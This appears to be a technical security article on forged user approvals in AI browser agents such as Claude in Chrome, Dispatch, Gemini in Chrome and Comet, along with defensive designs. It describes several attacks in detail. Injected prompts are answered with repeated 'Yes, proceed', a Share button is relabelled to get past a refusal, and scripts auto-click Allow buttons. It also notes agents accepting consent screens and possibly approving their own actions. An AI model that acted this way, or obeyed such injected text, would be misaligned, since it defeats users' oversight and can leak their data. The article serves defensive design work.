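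Anthropic's reason for closing the first report is reasonable, since companies routinely merge reports that share a cause and the missing check was one symptom of a larger problem. But that does not explain why the handler went eight releases without a one-line check, especially after Anthropic had closed the report that was supposed to cover it. Anthropic's argument about the second report is stronger, since Manifold agreed that nobody could exploit the parameter at the time. They disagreed over how much the panel should depend on the rest of the extension being free of mistakes. Manifold's caution seems justified, because the same extension had accepted prompts from the wrong senders only weeks before.

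### What the one-line fix would stop

Ax Sharma, the Manifold researcher who found the missing check, proposed adding one line at the top of the handler that rejects any click whose isTrusted value is false. The check would be reliable here because the handler runs in the extension's isolated world.

The line would block the attack that Manifold demonstrated. It would not block every way of starting a task without the user's intent.

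| Way of starting a task or skipping approval | Would the isTrusted check stop it? |
|---|---|
| A script on claude.ai dispatches a click or calls click() | Yes |
| A script plants or alters the button, and the user presses it | No, because the click is real |
| Automation software injects a mouse click | No, because the browser marks the click as trusted |
| Code sends the message that opens the panel, without a click | No, because the click handler never runs |
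| The panel opens with skipPermissions=true | No, because the panel does not consult the click |

The second row follows from how this handler worked. It took both the button and the task identifier from the page, where another extension can change them. Suppose a user means to try a practice task, but a hostile extension has replaced the button's task identifier with the Gmail one. The user's click is genuine and passes the test, but the panel loads the Gmail task. A hostile extension could also put its own copy of the button where the user is about to click for another reason.

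The fourth row describes a possible attack, not a known one. Neither Manifold nor The Hacker News reported that another extension could send the panel's opening message directly. But the one-line fix would not prevent it, and ClaudeBleed had worked through messages. Malwarebytes similarly criticized Anthropic's May repair, writing that it "changed what could be asked, but not who could ask it."

A more thorough fix would have the panel, in every mode, name the task and ask the user to start it whenever the request came from a web page. The user would then approve the task inside the extension, where other extensions' content scripts cannot reach. People who had chosen to work without interruptions would have to make one extra click, but only for tasks that began on claude.ai.

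The single-line check is still useful. Without it, a script could start a task at any moment, even while the user was away from the computer. The check would force an attacker to wait for the user to click in the right place, gain the ability to inject input, or find another flaw.

### Changes since July

The published inspections stop at version 1.0.80, so they do not show whether the extension's current handler checks isTrusted. Anthropic's Chrome Web Store listing showed version 1.0.84, dated July 28, and the company moved the extension from beta to general release on August 26, as @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供 プロンプトインジェクションをどう防ぐ？* reports. Anthropic's release announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, does not mention the forged click or the skipPermissions parameter.

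According to the announcement, the "Automatically approve" mode screens actions with a classifier, a separate piece of software that compares each action with the user's original request and blocks those that do not match. This screening affects how serious the flaw would be if it is still there.

After a forged click, however, the "original request" is the task that the script started. If the loaded prompt tells Claude to go through the Gmail inbox, opening Gmail matches that request. The classifier might still stop a step it classifies as unsafe, but Anthropic describes no check on who made the request. The approval box that made the difference between scores of 7.7 and 9.6 may therefore no longer appear for many users on the default setting.

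Anthropic's test results do not answer this question, because the tests covered malicious instructions hidden in web content and a forged click on the onboarding button contains none. In those tests, with all the safeguards running, no attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3 percent succeeded against Fable 5. The general release may have made the results of a forged task easier to steal. Users can now continue a Claude for Chrome conversation in Claude's web app, which could put Claude's answer on a page that the hostile extension can read.

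Later research found related weaknesses. In September, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that malicious extensions could manipulate Claude in Chrome, as well as the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon. In November, Weizman described in *ThisBash Escape* an attack on Dispatch, a feature for sending work from claude.ai to an agent on the user's computer. The script clicked the Allow buttons automatically, so it forged the approval as well as the request.

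Google has announced that it will ban Chrome extensions that manipulate AI assistants, according to Playtech's *Breșă în Claude pentru Chrome*. A ban could remove some hostile extensions from the store but would not change how a legitimate extension handles a forged click. In July, The Hacker News advised users to turn off "Act without asking" and to review which other extensions could read or change data on claude.ai. Turning off "Act without asking" now also means switching from automatic to manual approval. This restores the approval box, but clicks can still be forged, so the user still has to recognise a request they never made.

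## Checking who sent an approval and where it was given

An isTrusted check protects only the handler that receives the click. In the 40-euro payment, the code behind the Allow button cannot move money itself. It sends a message to a more privileged component, perhaps containing only the request number and the word "allowed". The message does not include the event's isTrusted flag. The handler could add the flag, but that would prove nothing, because any script able to send the message could write "isTrusted: true" in it.

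The component that receives the message therefore has to determine whether to trust the sender. The information available for this check depends on how the message arrived.

### From the page to the desktop

Suppose the Allow button is on a website, the agent's extension runs in the browser, and a desktop program makes the payment. The approval may pass from the page through the extension's content script and background code to the desktop program.

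The content script can attach its own handler to the button and check isTrusted on the click event. Alternatively, the page's script can handle the click and pass on the result with postMessage(). The content script can then check which origin the message came from, but not which script sent it.

When the content script sends a message to the background code, Chrome attaches the extension's ID and the address of the page. The background code can use these to reject messages from other extensions and the wrong websites. It doesn't receive the click event itself, so it relies on the content script to have checked the click.

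A website can also message the extension directly. Every extension has a manifest, a file that declares its permissions and settings. LayerX explains that one setting, externally_connectable, defines which outside websites or extensions may send the extension messages. Chrome enforces this list and reports the sender's origin.

Messages commonly reach the desktop program by one of two routes. With Chrome's native messaging, the browser starts the desktop program for the extension, and the program's configuration lists the extension IDs that may use it. The other route runs through the company's server, which relays messages from a website to a desktop program signed in to the same account. The desktop program can then verify only that the message came from a valid session on that account.

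| Receiver | How the approval arrives | What the receiver can establish | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content script | Click event on the button | That no script dispatched the click | That a person made it, and that the button is genuine |
| Content script | postMessage() from the page | The page's origin | Which script sent it, and whether anyone clicked |
| Background code | Message from its own content script | The extension's ID and the page's address | That the content script checked the click |
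| Background code | Message from a website | The website's origin | Which script sent it, and whether anyone clicked |
| Desktop program | Native messaging | The extension's ID | Everything that happened inside the browser |
| Desktop program | The company's server | The account | The device, the page, the script and the click |

### Scripts that share a page

Every script that runs as part of a page has that page's origin. In some cases, this includes code from an unrelated extension.

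When a content script sends a message to another extension from its isolated world, Chrome attaches the ID of the script's own extension, so the receiver can reject the message. But an extension can also ask Chrome to run a content script in the "main world", where it shares variables and functions with the page's own code. Chrome then reports the script's messages as coming from the website. That origin is correct, but the receiver can't tell from it which script sent the message.

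An isTrusted check written into the page's own code has the same problem. A hostile script in the main world can pass the site's handler an invented event, as Barth and Zbarsky pointed out, or call the site's approval function directly. It can also bypass the page's code and send the server the network request that a real approval would produce, and the browser will attach the user's session cookie as it would after a real click.

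The script can also interfere with a real decision. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that an extension can override a page's network functions before a request leaves the page. The user might press Deny while the server receives a request marked "allowed".

Extensions already use this technique, though the known case involves spying rather than forged approvals. G DATA's *Browser addons spy on AI chats* (2026) describes Urban VPN, an extension rated 4.7 stars in the Chrome Web Store. Version 5.10.3 contained a script that overrode the network requests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and five other AI services to collect conversations, whether or not the VPN was connected.

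Approvals typed into a chat are even easier to forge. The box where the user types is part of the page's DOM, so an extension that can change the page can write "yes" in it. Gispan, in *Top 5 GenAI Tools Vulnerable to Man-in-the-Prompt Attack, Billions Could Be Affected*, reports test extensions that put prompts into ChatGPT and Gemini this way. The ChatGPT extension also extracted the answer and hid what it had done.

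### ShadowPrompt

In December 2025 the security company Koi found that any website could send prompts to Anthropic's Chrome extension. The user only had to visit the site. Koi's *ShadowPrompt* traces the flaw to an externally connectable address so broad that the extension accepted messages from every subdomain of claude.ai. One type of message, onboarding_task, carried a prompt that Claude treated as the user's own.

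One of the subdomains, a-cdn.claude.ai, hosted components from Arkose Labs, which supplies puzzles for telling people from bots. An old version of one puzzle was still online. It accepted messages from any website without checking their origin, and it displayed text from those messages as HTML without removing scripts.

An attacker's website could load this old puzzle in an invisible frame and send it text containing a script. The script ran under the subdomain's origin, so the extension accepted its prompt. Browsers normally keep unrelated websites apart, but the puzzle and then the extension each accepted a message they should have refused.

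Anthropic confirmed the report within a day. On January 15, 2026, it released a version that accepted messages only from the exact origin https://claude.ai, and Koi verified three days later that the attack no longer worked. Anthropic closed the report on January 27 but reopened it two days later because people with older versions were still exposed while the old puzzle was online. Arkose Labs fixed the puzzle on February 19. Koi advises users to have version 1.0.41 or later.

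The exact-origin check was the right fix for the subdomain problem, but it did not change what a script on claude.ai itself could do. The onboarding_task message could still carry any prompt.

### ClaudeBleed

LayerX used the same type of message in April 2026. Its test extension ran a content script in the main world of claude.ai, so the message came from the origin that Anthropic's January fix required. The extension then passed the prompt to Claude. LayerX got Claude to share a Google Drive file with an outsider, send email, and take source code from a private GitHub repository.

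LayerX says that an extension with no permissions could do this, and CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* repeats the point. The permissions list in the extension's manifest can be empty, but the manifest must still list the sites where a content script runs. Chrome treats this as access to those sites and normally warns the user at installation. Software that scores extensions only by their listed permissions would miss this access.

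Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as sending mail, but the script answered through the channel it was already using. It sent "Yes, proceed" repeatedly until Claude went ahead, even where Claude had asked for a more specific reply. LayerX concluded that confirmation depended on the state of the conversation and not on the user's intent.

The approval in this attack was text, so there was no click to check, and the model determined whether the text counted as approval. By Kodathala and colleagues' criterion, such an approval adds no protection, because anyone who can send the request can also send the approval.

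Claude consistently refused to share an organisation's files with outsiders. To get around this, LayerX changed the page Claude was viewing, removing words such as "private" and relabelling the Share button "Request feedback". It then told Claude to click that button, and Claude shared the file. The script could not read Claude's replies in the side panel, so LayerX repeated its requests and watched for results such as a sent email.

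Anthropic replied to the report within a day, on April 28. It said it already knew of the problem and would remove the message handler in the next release. Version 1.0.70, released on May 6, kept the handler but added an approval step in the side panel. This was an improvement, because another extension's script cannot press a button there.

LayerX found two ways around the new step. Users who had chosen "Act without asking" never saw it. For everyone else, a hostile extension could start a second side-panel session that behaved as if the user had chosen that mode. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* notes that the user wasn't told about the switch and couldn't refuse it.

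Anthropic's list of nine fixed tasks then stopped the attacker from choosing the wording, but the forged click still worked because the extension could not identify who sent the request. Anthropic later told Manifold that the ClaudeBleed report was still open.

### Approving a desktop agent's actions in a web page

The risk is greater when the agent runs on the desktop. Claude Desktop can run commands on the user's computer, and Dispatch lets people send it tasks from a phone. Weizman, a researcher at Forever Security, found that Dispatch also accepted an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) adds that the website showed no link to the feature, so a user might not have known it could be reached there.

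The attack required an extension that could run scripts on claude.ai. The user had to be signed in to both the website and Claude Desktop, with Dispatch turned on, and the computer had to be awake with the app open. In the test, a script opened Dispatch in the page and sent Claude four prompts to install a software package. Claude hesitated because the package was unfamiliar. The script sent a reassuring reply written as if by the user, and Claude continued.

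Claude also asked for approval before acting, but the requests appeared in the web page that the script controlled. Every second, the script clicked any Allow button it found. Claude then installed the package, whose installation script opened the Calculator app. The same step could have stolen files or installed a backdoor.

An isTrusted check on the Allow buttons might have stopped the clicks in this test, but it would not have secured the approval. The script ran in the same page and Dispatch's API accepted the same session, so a script could probably have sent the approval without using a button. As in the last row of the table above, Claude Desktop could identify the account that had approved the installation, but not how the approval was given.

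Forever Security ran the browser and Claude Desktop on one computer. It says the attack would also work across two computers signed in to the same account, which follows from how Dispatch works, but it did not demonstrate this. It also says, without demonstrating it, that Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions allow the same attack.

Weizman reported the flaw on May 14. According to Forever Security, Anthropic accepted it as valid on May 19 and closed it as a duplicate of an issue it had found internally. On October 13 Anthropic told the researchers it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. In early November The Hacker News found that the Dispatch help page did not mention a retirement. The page said Dispatch was closed to new users, but existing users on some plans "can keep using it for now."

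Lyons, in *Anthropic won't fix a Claude Dispatch flaw*, wrote that month that Anthropic had taken no action to fix the flaw. Refusing new users limits how many people are exposed, but it doesn't protect those who already use the feature. Retiring Dispatch would not help with the two other features if Forever Security is right about them.

### Built-in assistants in five browsers

Other companies besides Anthropic have also trusted a web page too much. In September 2026, Forever Security published BragJack, a set of attacks on Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) explains that in each product, the model runs on the company's servers, and a privileged part of the browser carries out its commands but accepts them only from a trusted web page.

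An extension cannot send commands directly to the privileged part, but it can change web pages. Forever Security's test extension used two common permissions, one for changing pages and one called declarativeNetRequest, which ad blockers use to block or alter network traffic. These permissions let it insert its own code into the trusted page and send commands from there.

| Product | What let the extension in | What it could then do | Severity score and repair |
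|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | It could alter the Gemini page inside Chrome's privileged panel | Read local files, take screenshots, use the camera and microphone | 8.8; fixed in January 2026 |
| Comet | The agent trusted several Perplexity domains, including a weaker test domain | Control the agent, read local files and browsing history, take screenshots | No CVE entry |
| Edge | It could supply a prompt while the agent was switching modes | Control the agent | 4.2; fixed in July 2026 |
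| Opera Neon | A variant of the same method | Control the agent | No CVE entry |
| Claude in Chrome | A trusted marketing page could pass prompts to the side panel | Control the agent | No CVE entry |

The Chrome case shows that an extension can sometimes tamper with a panel drawn by the browser. Unit 42 explains that extensions are allowed to alter gemini.google.com in an ordinary tab, where doing so gives them no special powers. Chrome's Gemini panel loaded the same web app but connected it to local files, the camera and the microphone. Google had kept extensions from controlling the browser, but they could still rewrite the panel's page, which had that control. The attack only required the user to open the panel. Unit 42 reported the flaw in October 2025.

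Comet had the same flaw that made ShadowPrompt possible. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA* describes how the extension stopped a Perplexity test domain from redirecting to the main site, then ran its code there. The hijacked agent summarised the last five emails in the test account and sent the summary to another address. A list of trusted domains fails to protect the agent if an attacker can run code on any one of them.

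In Edge, the agent has separate modes for thinking and acting. According to Хакер's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026), Weizman forced a prompt on the agent as it switched modes and then restored its ability to act. Checking the mode is of little use if the prompt can change afterward.

Weizman calls the method "prompt forcing". A forced prompt arrives through the channel reserved for the user, whereas the model may recognise text injected into a web page or email as untrusted. The attacker can also answer the model's objections, as in the Dispatch test.

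The evidence is strongest for Chrome and Edge, where the flaws have CVE entries and the vendors released fixes. The Hacker News notes that the Comet, Opera Neon and Claude findings rest on Forever Security's own account, though the company says it received bounties of $7,000 from Perplexity, $900 from Opera and $600 from Anthropic. Ankura (2026) says the vendors have patched the flaws but doesn't say which versions of these three products contain the fixes. Nobody has reported a real attack.

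### Authenticating the sender

A receiver should accept messages only from exact origins or extension IDs, and from as few as possible. This rule would have prevented ShadowPrompt and the use of Comet's test domain. Each sender should also be able to send only the types of message it needs. For example, a marketing page may need to open the side panel but not to supply the prompt.

LayerX recommends going further by restricting externally_connectable to trusted extension IDs and requiring signed requests from pages. The first change would close the direct route from claude.ai, but it would also stop the website from starting tasks that way. Signed requests offer limited protection because the page needs a key or token to sign with, and a hostile script in the main world can read the token or call the page's signing function. The script could then get a valid signature for a request that the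 site's own code never made.

No check on a website's messages can therefore tell the site's code from another script running as part of the page. A safer rule is that a website may ask for an action but can never approve one. In a Chrome extension, the background code can enforce this by accepting approvals only from the extension's own approval page:

```js
chrome.runtime.onMessage.addListener((message, sender) => {
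  if (message.type !== "approve") return;
  if (sender.url !== chrome.runtime.getURL("approval.html")) return;
  approvePending(message.requestId);
});
```

The third line rejects approvals from content scripts, because Chrome lists the address of the website they run in as the sender's address. Messages from websites and other extensions arrive through a separate event, onMessageExternal, whose handler should not be able to approve anything. The approval page's click handler can still check isTrusted.

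### Where the approval appears

This arrangement works only if other extensions cannot change the approval page. An extension's side panel meets that condition when it loads its code from the extension's own package. LayerX found that its test extension could neither read Claude's panel nor press the approval button in it. Gemini's panel did not meet the condition because it loaded a web app over the network, and an extension could alter the app as it loaded.

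For an agent on the desktop, the approval request can appear in the desktop app, but that is inconvenient for a feature like Dispatch, which people use when they are away from the computer. The phone app could show the request instead, because a browser extension cannot reach into it. Anthropic's server would then have to refuse approvals from browser sessions, since otherwise an attacker would use the browser.

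A protected panel still accepts injected mouse clicks, and the user still has to recognise a request that someone else started.

### Enforcing the decision

The component that carries out the action should also keep the record of whether the user has approved it. In the 40-euro example, the payment code would store the transfer as "waiting". Only a message from the approval page could change that to "approved", and the code would check the record again just before paying.

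With this design, a "Yes, proceed" message in the chat would have no effect on the payment. The model might treat the message as the user's approval and try to go ahead, but the transfer would still be waiting for approval in the payment code. LayerX recommends making each approval single-use and tying it to a specific action, so that a script cannot replay an old one.

The permission mode needs the same protection as the approvals. Anthropic's May repair put the approval decision in the right place, but a hostile extension could start a session that required no approvals. The stored record suggested earlier for scheduled tasks would prevent this too, if the privileged code required such a record before starting any session without approvals.

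Enforcement is harder for agents that work by clicking on websites. If an agent shares a file through a dedicated function, the function call identifies the file and its recipient to the privileged code. If the agent clicks a button in Google Drive, the privileged code detects a click on an element labelled "Request feedback". It has to infer what the click will do, partly from a page that an attacker may have changed.

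### Controlling installed extensions

All the attacks described here except ShadowPrompt start with a hostile or compromised browser extension. Malwarebytes advises users to keep as few extensions as possible. Organisations can allow only extensions they have reviewed. They have many to review, since Gispan reports that 99 percent of enterprise users have at least one extension and 53 percent have more than ten.

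Reviewing an extension at installation can't rule out later trouble. Unit 42 has seen attackers buy or hijack legitimate extensions and send malicious updates to people who had already installed them. Popularity doesn't guarantee safety either. The Hacker News reported that Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, an extension with about 1.6 million installations, in July 2026 after researchers found a dormant data collector in it.

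Features that connect devices can also expose work computers to browsers the employer doesn't manage. If an employee uses the same personal Claude account on a home computer and a work laptop, with Dispatch turned on, a browser extension on the home computer could send commands to the laptop. Forever Security says it has seen personal accounts set up this way on its customers' work computers. The employer can turn off Dispatch on the laptop but can't control what the employee installs at home.

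## Automation tools and agents that produce trusted clicks

Software can press the buttons on an approval panel even when no other extension can alter the panel. Testing tools, accessibility aids and AI agents all use interfaces that send mouse or keyboard input to the browser from outside the page, which is called input injection. The browser treats this input as if it came from hardware, so isTrusted is true and a mouse press also counts as user activation.

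These interfaces have ordinary uses. For example, developers need injected input to test that an Allow button with an isTrusted check still accepts a real press.

### The DevTools Protocol

The Chrome DevTools Protocol is a set of commands that let another program inspect and control Chrome. Its Input commands produce mouse, keyboard and touch input. In the copy of the protocol reference hosted by React Native, the mouse command takes an event type such as mousePressed or mouseReleased. To click Allow, a program sends a press and then a release at the button's coordinates. The pointer on the screen does not move. The program can also set details such as the radius of a finger's contact with the screen, according to the file in which Chromium (2017) defines these commands.

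A program can use the protocol if someone has started Chrome with remote debugging on. The debugging port requires no password, so any program that can reach it can control the browser. Malware used this to steal cookies, and since version 136 Chrome has ignored the relevant command-line switches for the user's normal profile. They still work with a separate profile. Chrome 144 added another way to connect to the normal profile. The user must first turn it on, then approve each connection in a dialog.

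Extensions can send the same commands. Chrome for Developers' *chrome.debugger* explains that an extension must first declare the "debugger" permission in its manifest and attach to a tab. Chrome limits extensions to certain groups of commands, including Input. At installation, Chrome warns that the extension can access the page debugger and change data on all websites. While the extension is attached, a bar across the top of the browser shows its name and a notice that it has started debugging, and the user can cancel the session there.

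In a Chromium mailing-list thread, *Add support for emitting isTrusted=true events from the chrome extension content script* (2023), a developer named Daniel reported that chrome.debugger seemed to be the only interface that let an extension produce trusted events. Daniel wanted to give people an alternative way to control the browser, and objected to opening a debugging session for that.

The warning bar can also confuse users. Lightrun reproduces a 2020 discussion between developers of Browserpass, a password manager extension that used the debugger permission to press Enter after filling in a login form. One user saw the bar while signing in to a bank and became very worried. The developers considered dropping the permission and letting users press Enter themselves. But people who use an agent every day see the bar so often that they learn little from it about any particular click.

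### WebDriver

WebDriver is the W3C's standard for automating browsers, mainly for testing. A test program sends commands to a driver, which passes them to the browser. The page receives trusted events, as it does with the DevTools Protocol.

Someone has to start the browser through the driver, and Safari also requires the user to allow remote automation in its settings. The browser then makes the automation visible. Chrome shows a notice bar that automated test software is controlling it, Firefox puts a robot icon in the address bar, and Safari covers the page with a transparent pane that catches stray clicks from people.

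A page can check the property navigator.webdriver, which the WebDriver standard defines as true while the browser is under remote control. The property applies to the whole browser, so it stays true even when a person presses the button. An extension that uses the debugger permission in an ordinary browser does not set it, and software that controls the browser can hide the value from the page, so a site can't treat false as evidence of a person.

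### Input through the operating system

A program can inject input without using any browser interface. On Windows, the SendInput function adds mouse and keyboard input to the stream coming from the hardware. It requires no permission from the user and shows no warning. Windows stops a program from sending input to one with higher privileges, but a browser normally runs with the same privileges as the user's other programs.

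On a Mac, the user has to allow the program under Accessibility in the privacy settings, and that one decision covers later clicks in other applications. On Linux, the requirement depends on the display system. Under the older X11, a program connected to the display can generally inject input without a permission prompt. Desktops built on its successor, Wayland, usually show one first.

Accessibility interfaces can also activate a button directly, without a pointer, and screen readers and voice control software depend on this. The page normally receives the same trusted click as it would from a mouse. Otherwise, people who operate a computer by voice couldn't approve anything in a product that checks isTrusted. Rejecting all injected input is impractical for the same reason, even where the operating system can identify it.

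| Interface | Permission needed | What the user sees | What the page receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DevTools Protocol, from another program | Remote debugging switched on, with a separate profile or the user's consent | A dialog and a bar for the normal profile; possibly nothing for a separate one | Trusted events |
| DevTools Protocol, from an extension | The debugger permission | A warning at installation, and a bar while the extension is attached | Trusted events |
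| WebDriver | A browser started through a driver | A bar, icon or other marking | Trusted events; navigator.webdriver is true |
| Windows SendInput | None, for a browser running with the same privileges | Nothing | Trusted events |
| macOS input and accessibility functions | Accessibility access in the privacy settings | A request before the program first gets access | Trusted events |

### An agent at the button

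According to InfoQ (2026), an agent usually presses a button on an ordinary website by downloading the page's DOM, working out what each button does, analysing screenshots and deducing the coordinates for a simulated click. An extension can deliver that click through the debugger permission, and a separate program can use the DevTools Protocol directly. A computer-use agent, which operates the whole desktop, may work from screenshots alone and move the pointer through the operating system. If the agent is part of the browser, the browser can create the input internally without the debugger permission.

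Suppose the user's bank shows its own page with a "Confirm payment" button before it sends the 40 euros. If the agent clicks it, the bank's page receives a trusted click in the user's signed-in session, from the user's usual browser and network address. The event has no field that identifies who decided to press the button, so the bank may mistake the agent's confirmation for the user's.

At a November 2025 W3C session, Alan Buxey remarked that an agent "can just click 'yes'" when a site asks for confirmation (minutes of *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model*, W3C, 2025). *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) reports that agents have accepted consent screens that their task did not call for.

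### Keeping the agent away from its own approvals

An agent must not be able to operate the interface used to approve its actions. Whether a product meets this condition depends on where the agent's input can go.

An agent that works through an extension can click in any tab to which the extension attaches its debugger, including one that contains the Allow button. Putting the button in a side panel is safer, provided the extension never sends the agent's input there. The extension's privileged code should therefore keep a list of tabs in which the agent may act and block its input to any other target. Telling the model not to press Allow can't replace this check, because hostile text may cause the model to ignore the instruction.

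According to Chrome for Developers, an extension can attach its debugger to another extension's background page only if someone started Chrome with a special command-line switch. This protection does not cover mouse input from the operating system, which can reach a side panel as easily as a web page.

A computer-use agent is harder to contain because it can move the pointer anywhere on the screen, including over the approval panel. The product could reject the agent's clicks inside the panel, or suspend its mouse and keyboard functions while a request is open. Both measures fail if the agent can also run commands, because it could start a separate automation program to inject the click. An agent with command-line access might also use an open debugging port to control the browser that displays its own approval requests.

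A more robust setup runs the agent on a separate computer or virtual machine with its own screen and shows the approval request on the user's machine. The agent can then click anything on its own screen without reaching the Allow button. If the agent must work on the user's own desktop, the request can go to a phone the agent can't control, or to a system dialog that the operating system shields from injected input.

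Wherever the request appears, the agent must not have another way to send the approval. A virtual machine doesn't help if the agent holds a login token that lets it tell the server the user pressed Allow.

Developers can test the setup by instructing the agent to approve its own pending payment. The test should include every tool the agent has, since an agent that fails with the mouse may succeed with a command or a network request. No payment should go through, even if the model tries to approve it.

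The browser could enforce part of this separation itself. At the W3C session, a participant named Victor worried that agents and user agents (the standards term for browsers) were merging, and proposed treating them as separate. The browser, which behaves predictably, could then impose fixed rules on the unpredictable agent. For example, it could let the agent fill in a form but not press the final button. This would work for the browser's own agent, which the browser can identify, but not for a desktop program whose clicks arrive from the operating system.

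### Labels for agents

Some websites may be willing to let agents act but want to know when they do. WebMCP, a proposal from Google and Microsoft, comes closest to labeling agents' actions. It lets a site describe its functions as "tools" that an agent can call by name instead of searching for buttons.

A developer can turn an HTML form into a tool by adding a name and a description. Klepper and Beaufort (2026) explain in *Declarative API* that when an agent calls the tool, the browser focuses the form and fills in its fields, and the form stays visible to the user. The user must then press Submit, unless the developer has added the toolautosubmit attribute. The resulting submit event has an agentInvoked property, which they describe as true whenever an AI agent triggers the form.

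In practice the property covers more than that. In *Early Feedback from the Angular Team* (2026), Doug Parker, who works on Google's Angular framework, reports being surprised to find it true on forms without toolautosubmit. Beaufort replied that the property indicates whether the browser's agent filled in the form during the submission process. Parker suggested that agentPopulated or agentParticipated would be a more accurate name, and Beaufort liked both.

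For the 40-euro payment, agentInvoked is true whether the agent fills in the amount and the user checks it and presses Submit, or the agent fills in the amount and submits the form itself. A site that refused every submission with the flag set would therefore reject a payment the user had confirmed, while a site that accepted them all would allow one the agent had submitted itself.

Leaving toolautosubmit off a form doesn't guarantee that the user approved the submission either. The user is then meant to click Submit, but an agent that can also inject mouse input could fill in the form through WebMCP and click Submit itself.

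A false value is even weaker evidence. The browser can set the flag when the agent uses the tool, but if the agent fills in and submits the form with simulated mouse and keyboard input instead, the browser may not detect that an agent submitted it. The flag therefore depends on the agent using the tool and the browser supporting WebMCP.

A page can also fail to register an agent's edits before the form is submitted. Doug Parker found that filling in a form through WebMCP fired no change or input event, so Angular, which relies on those events, did not register the new values. An approval page with that flaw could display or submit old data after an agent had changed the fields. Parker asked for WebMCP to fire the ordinary change event, so that existing forms would register an agent's edits without special code.

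WebMCP remains experimental. Chrome for Developers (2026) offers it in an origin trial, a temporary test on real websites, starting with Chrome 149. The draft specification is a report from the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* project, and is neither a W3C standard nor on track to become one. Google's documentation for the form version, last updated on September 25, 2026, still includes agentInvoked.

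Browser makers disagree about the WebMCP proposal. According to Grigsby's *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (2026), Safari's team formally opposed it in June. The team argued that pages agents find hard to use should be fixed with better HTML and accessibility markup, which would also help people. Mozilla has shown interest, and WebMCP's developers are changing the design to win its support.

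The W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews proposals for their effect on the web as a whole, has not reached a decision on WebMCP. In an interim comment on October 26, the TAG raised the concern that WebMCP creates a description of a page that only agents can use (W3C TAG, *Incubation*, 2026). The group plans a separate document on agentic browsing, including how an agent takes on a user's identity.

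Judging by the thread, agentInvoked would also cover little of what agents do through WebMCP. The property belongs to form submissions, but most developers in the trial use the other version of the API, in which they write JavaScript functions for agents to call. Dominic Farolino of Google reported about 172 million registrations of such functions and roughly 20,000 of forms. Minutes from another August discussion put form registrations at a couple of million, which would still be a small share.

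A site can distinguish a call to a function written for agents, which comes through WebMCP, from a click on its own button. The call still doesn't show whether the user is watching. When asked about agents running with no person present, Farolino said the API can't verify whether a human is in control.

A site could instead ask for a person's input when the agent calls a tool. The draft includes requestUserInteraction(), which Chrome for Developers (2026) describes as a way to request user input while a tool is running. How to manage consent between the parties is still under discussion. The function would help with approvals only if the browser displayed the request where the agent could not answer it.

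### Why an agent might not identify itself

Even honest agents may have reasons to ignore a site's labels or withhold their own. At the W3C session, Thomas Steiner said that an agent helping a disabled user might need to ignore a "sensitive data" marking to complete the task. Another participant, recorded as AramZS, asked why a site wouldn't charge agents a different price. If sites used an agent label to raise prices or block access, users would want agents that left it out.

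Labels can still help a well-behaved agent. One participant in the session argued that marking sensitive parts of a page helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker needs to find only one sensitive item and can do so without hints. Another replied that the browser can't tell an honest site's markings from a malicious site's. A shop could mark its real purchase button as unsafe and steer agents to a button with a higher price.

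None of this stops a hijacked agent. A site can use a label to offer cooperative agents a separate path, perhaps one that prepares a payment and holds it until the owner approves, but it can't conclude that an unlabelled click came from a person.

### Signed agent identification

A cryptographic signature is harder to fake than a label. The agent's operator signs each web request with a private key and publishes the matching public key. The receiving site uses the public key to verify that the request came from that operator and that nobody changed the signed parts in transit. The Internet Engineering Task Force published a general method for this in 2024, called HTTP Message Signatures. OpenAI has used it to identify requests from ChatGPT's agent.

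The method suits an agent whose browser runs on the operator's servers, where the operator can protect the key. If the browser runs on the user's computer, other software there could copy the key and sign requests as the agent.

A valid signature proves which company's agent sent the request, but not that the user approved the payment in it. Some services let the user take over the agent's browser for a sensitive step, and a request sent after the user's click could carry the same signature as one sent after the agent's. The bank would need separate evidence to tell who clicked.

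An agent can avoid being recognised by sending unsigned requests. A site that refused all unsigned traffic would also block people using ordinary browsers, which don't sign their requests this way. Signatures can therefore support a rule such as "this agent may prepare payments but not confirm them" only if the agent identifies itself.

### Pointer and typing patterns

The remaining approach is to look for differences in how people and software move the pointer and type. A person's pointer usually accelerates towards a button, slows near it and may overshoot. A simple automation program clicks the exact centre of the button without first moving the pointer. People also type with uneven gaps between keys, while software may enter a whole sentence at once.

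A script in the page can record these patterns from ordinary pointer and keyboard events, and a classifier can estimate whether a person produced them. In *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse* (2020), Acien and colleagues built a benchmark of 15,000 mouse movements, some recorded from 58 people and others generated with varying realism. Their detector identified highly realistic artificial movements with an average accuracy of 93 percent, using only one movement at a time. Mathematical functions and a neural network generated the artificial movements, not AI agents using websites, so the result does not give an error rate for today's agents.

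Even 93 percent accuracy would be too low for approving payments. Suppose a detector misclassified 7 percent of both human and agent clicks, and agents produced 10 of every 1,000 clicks on Allow. On average, it would stop about 9 of the 10 agent clicks but also refuse about 69 of the 990 human clicks, so nearly nine in ten refusals would be mistakes.

An agent could also try again. If each attempt had an independent 7 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten would pass would be 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 percent. Limiting attempts would help, but it would also lock out some people whom the detector had wrongly refused.

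The error rate could be higher for an agent that adapts its movements to the detector. The DevTools Protocol lets the sender choose the position and timing of each movement, so software can move the pointer along a curved path with irregular pauses, or replay a movement recorded from the user. An attacker who can obtain the detector, or test against it repeatedly, can adjust the movements until they pass.

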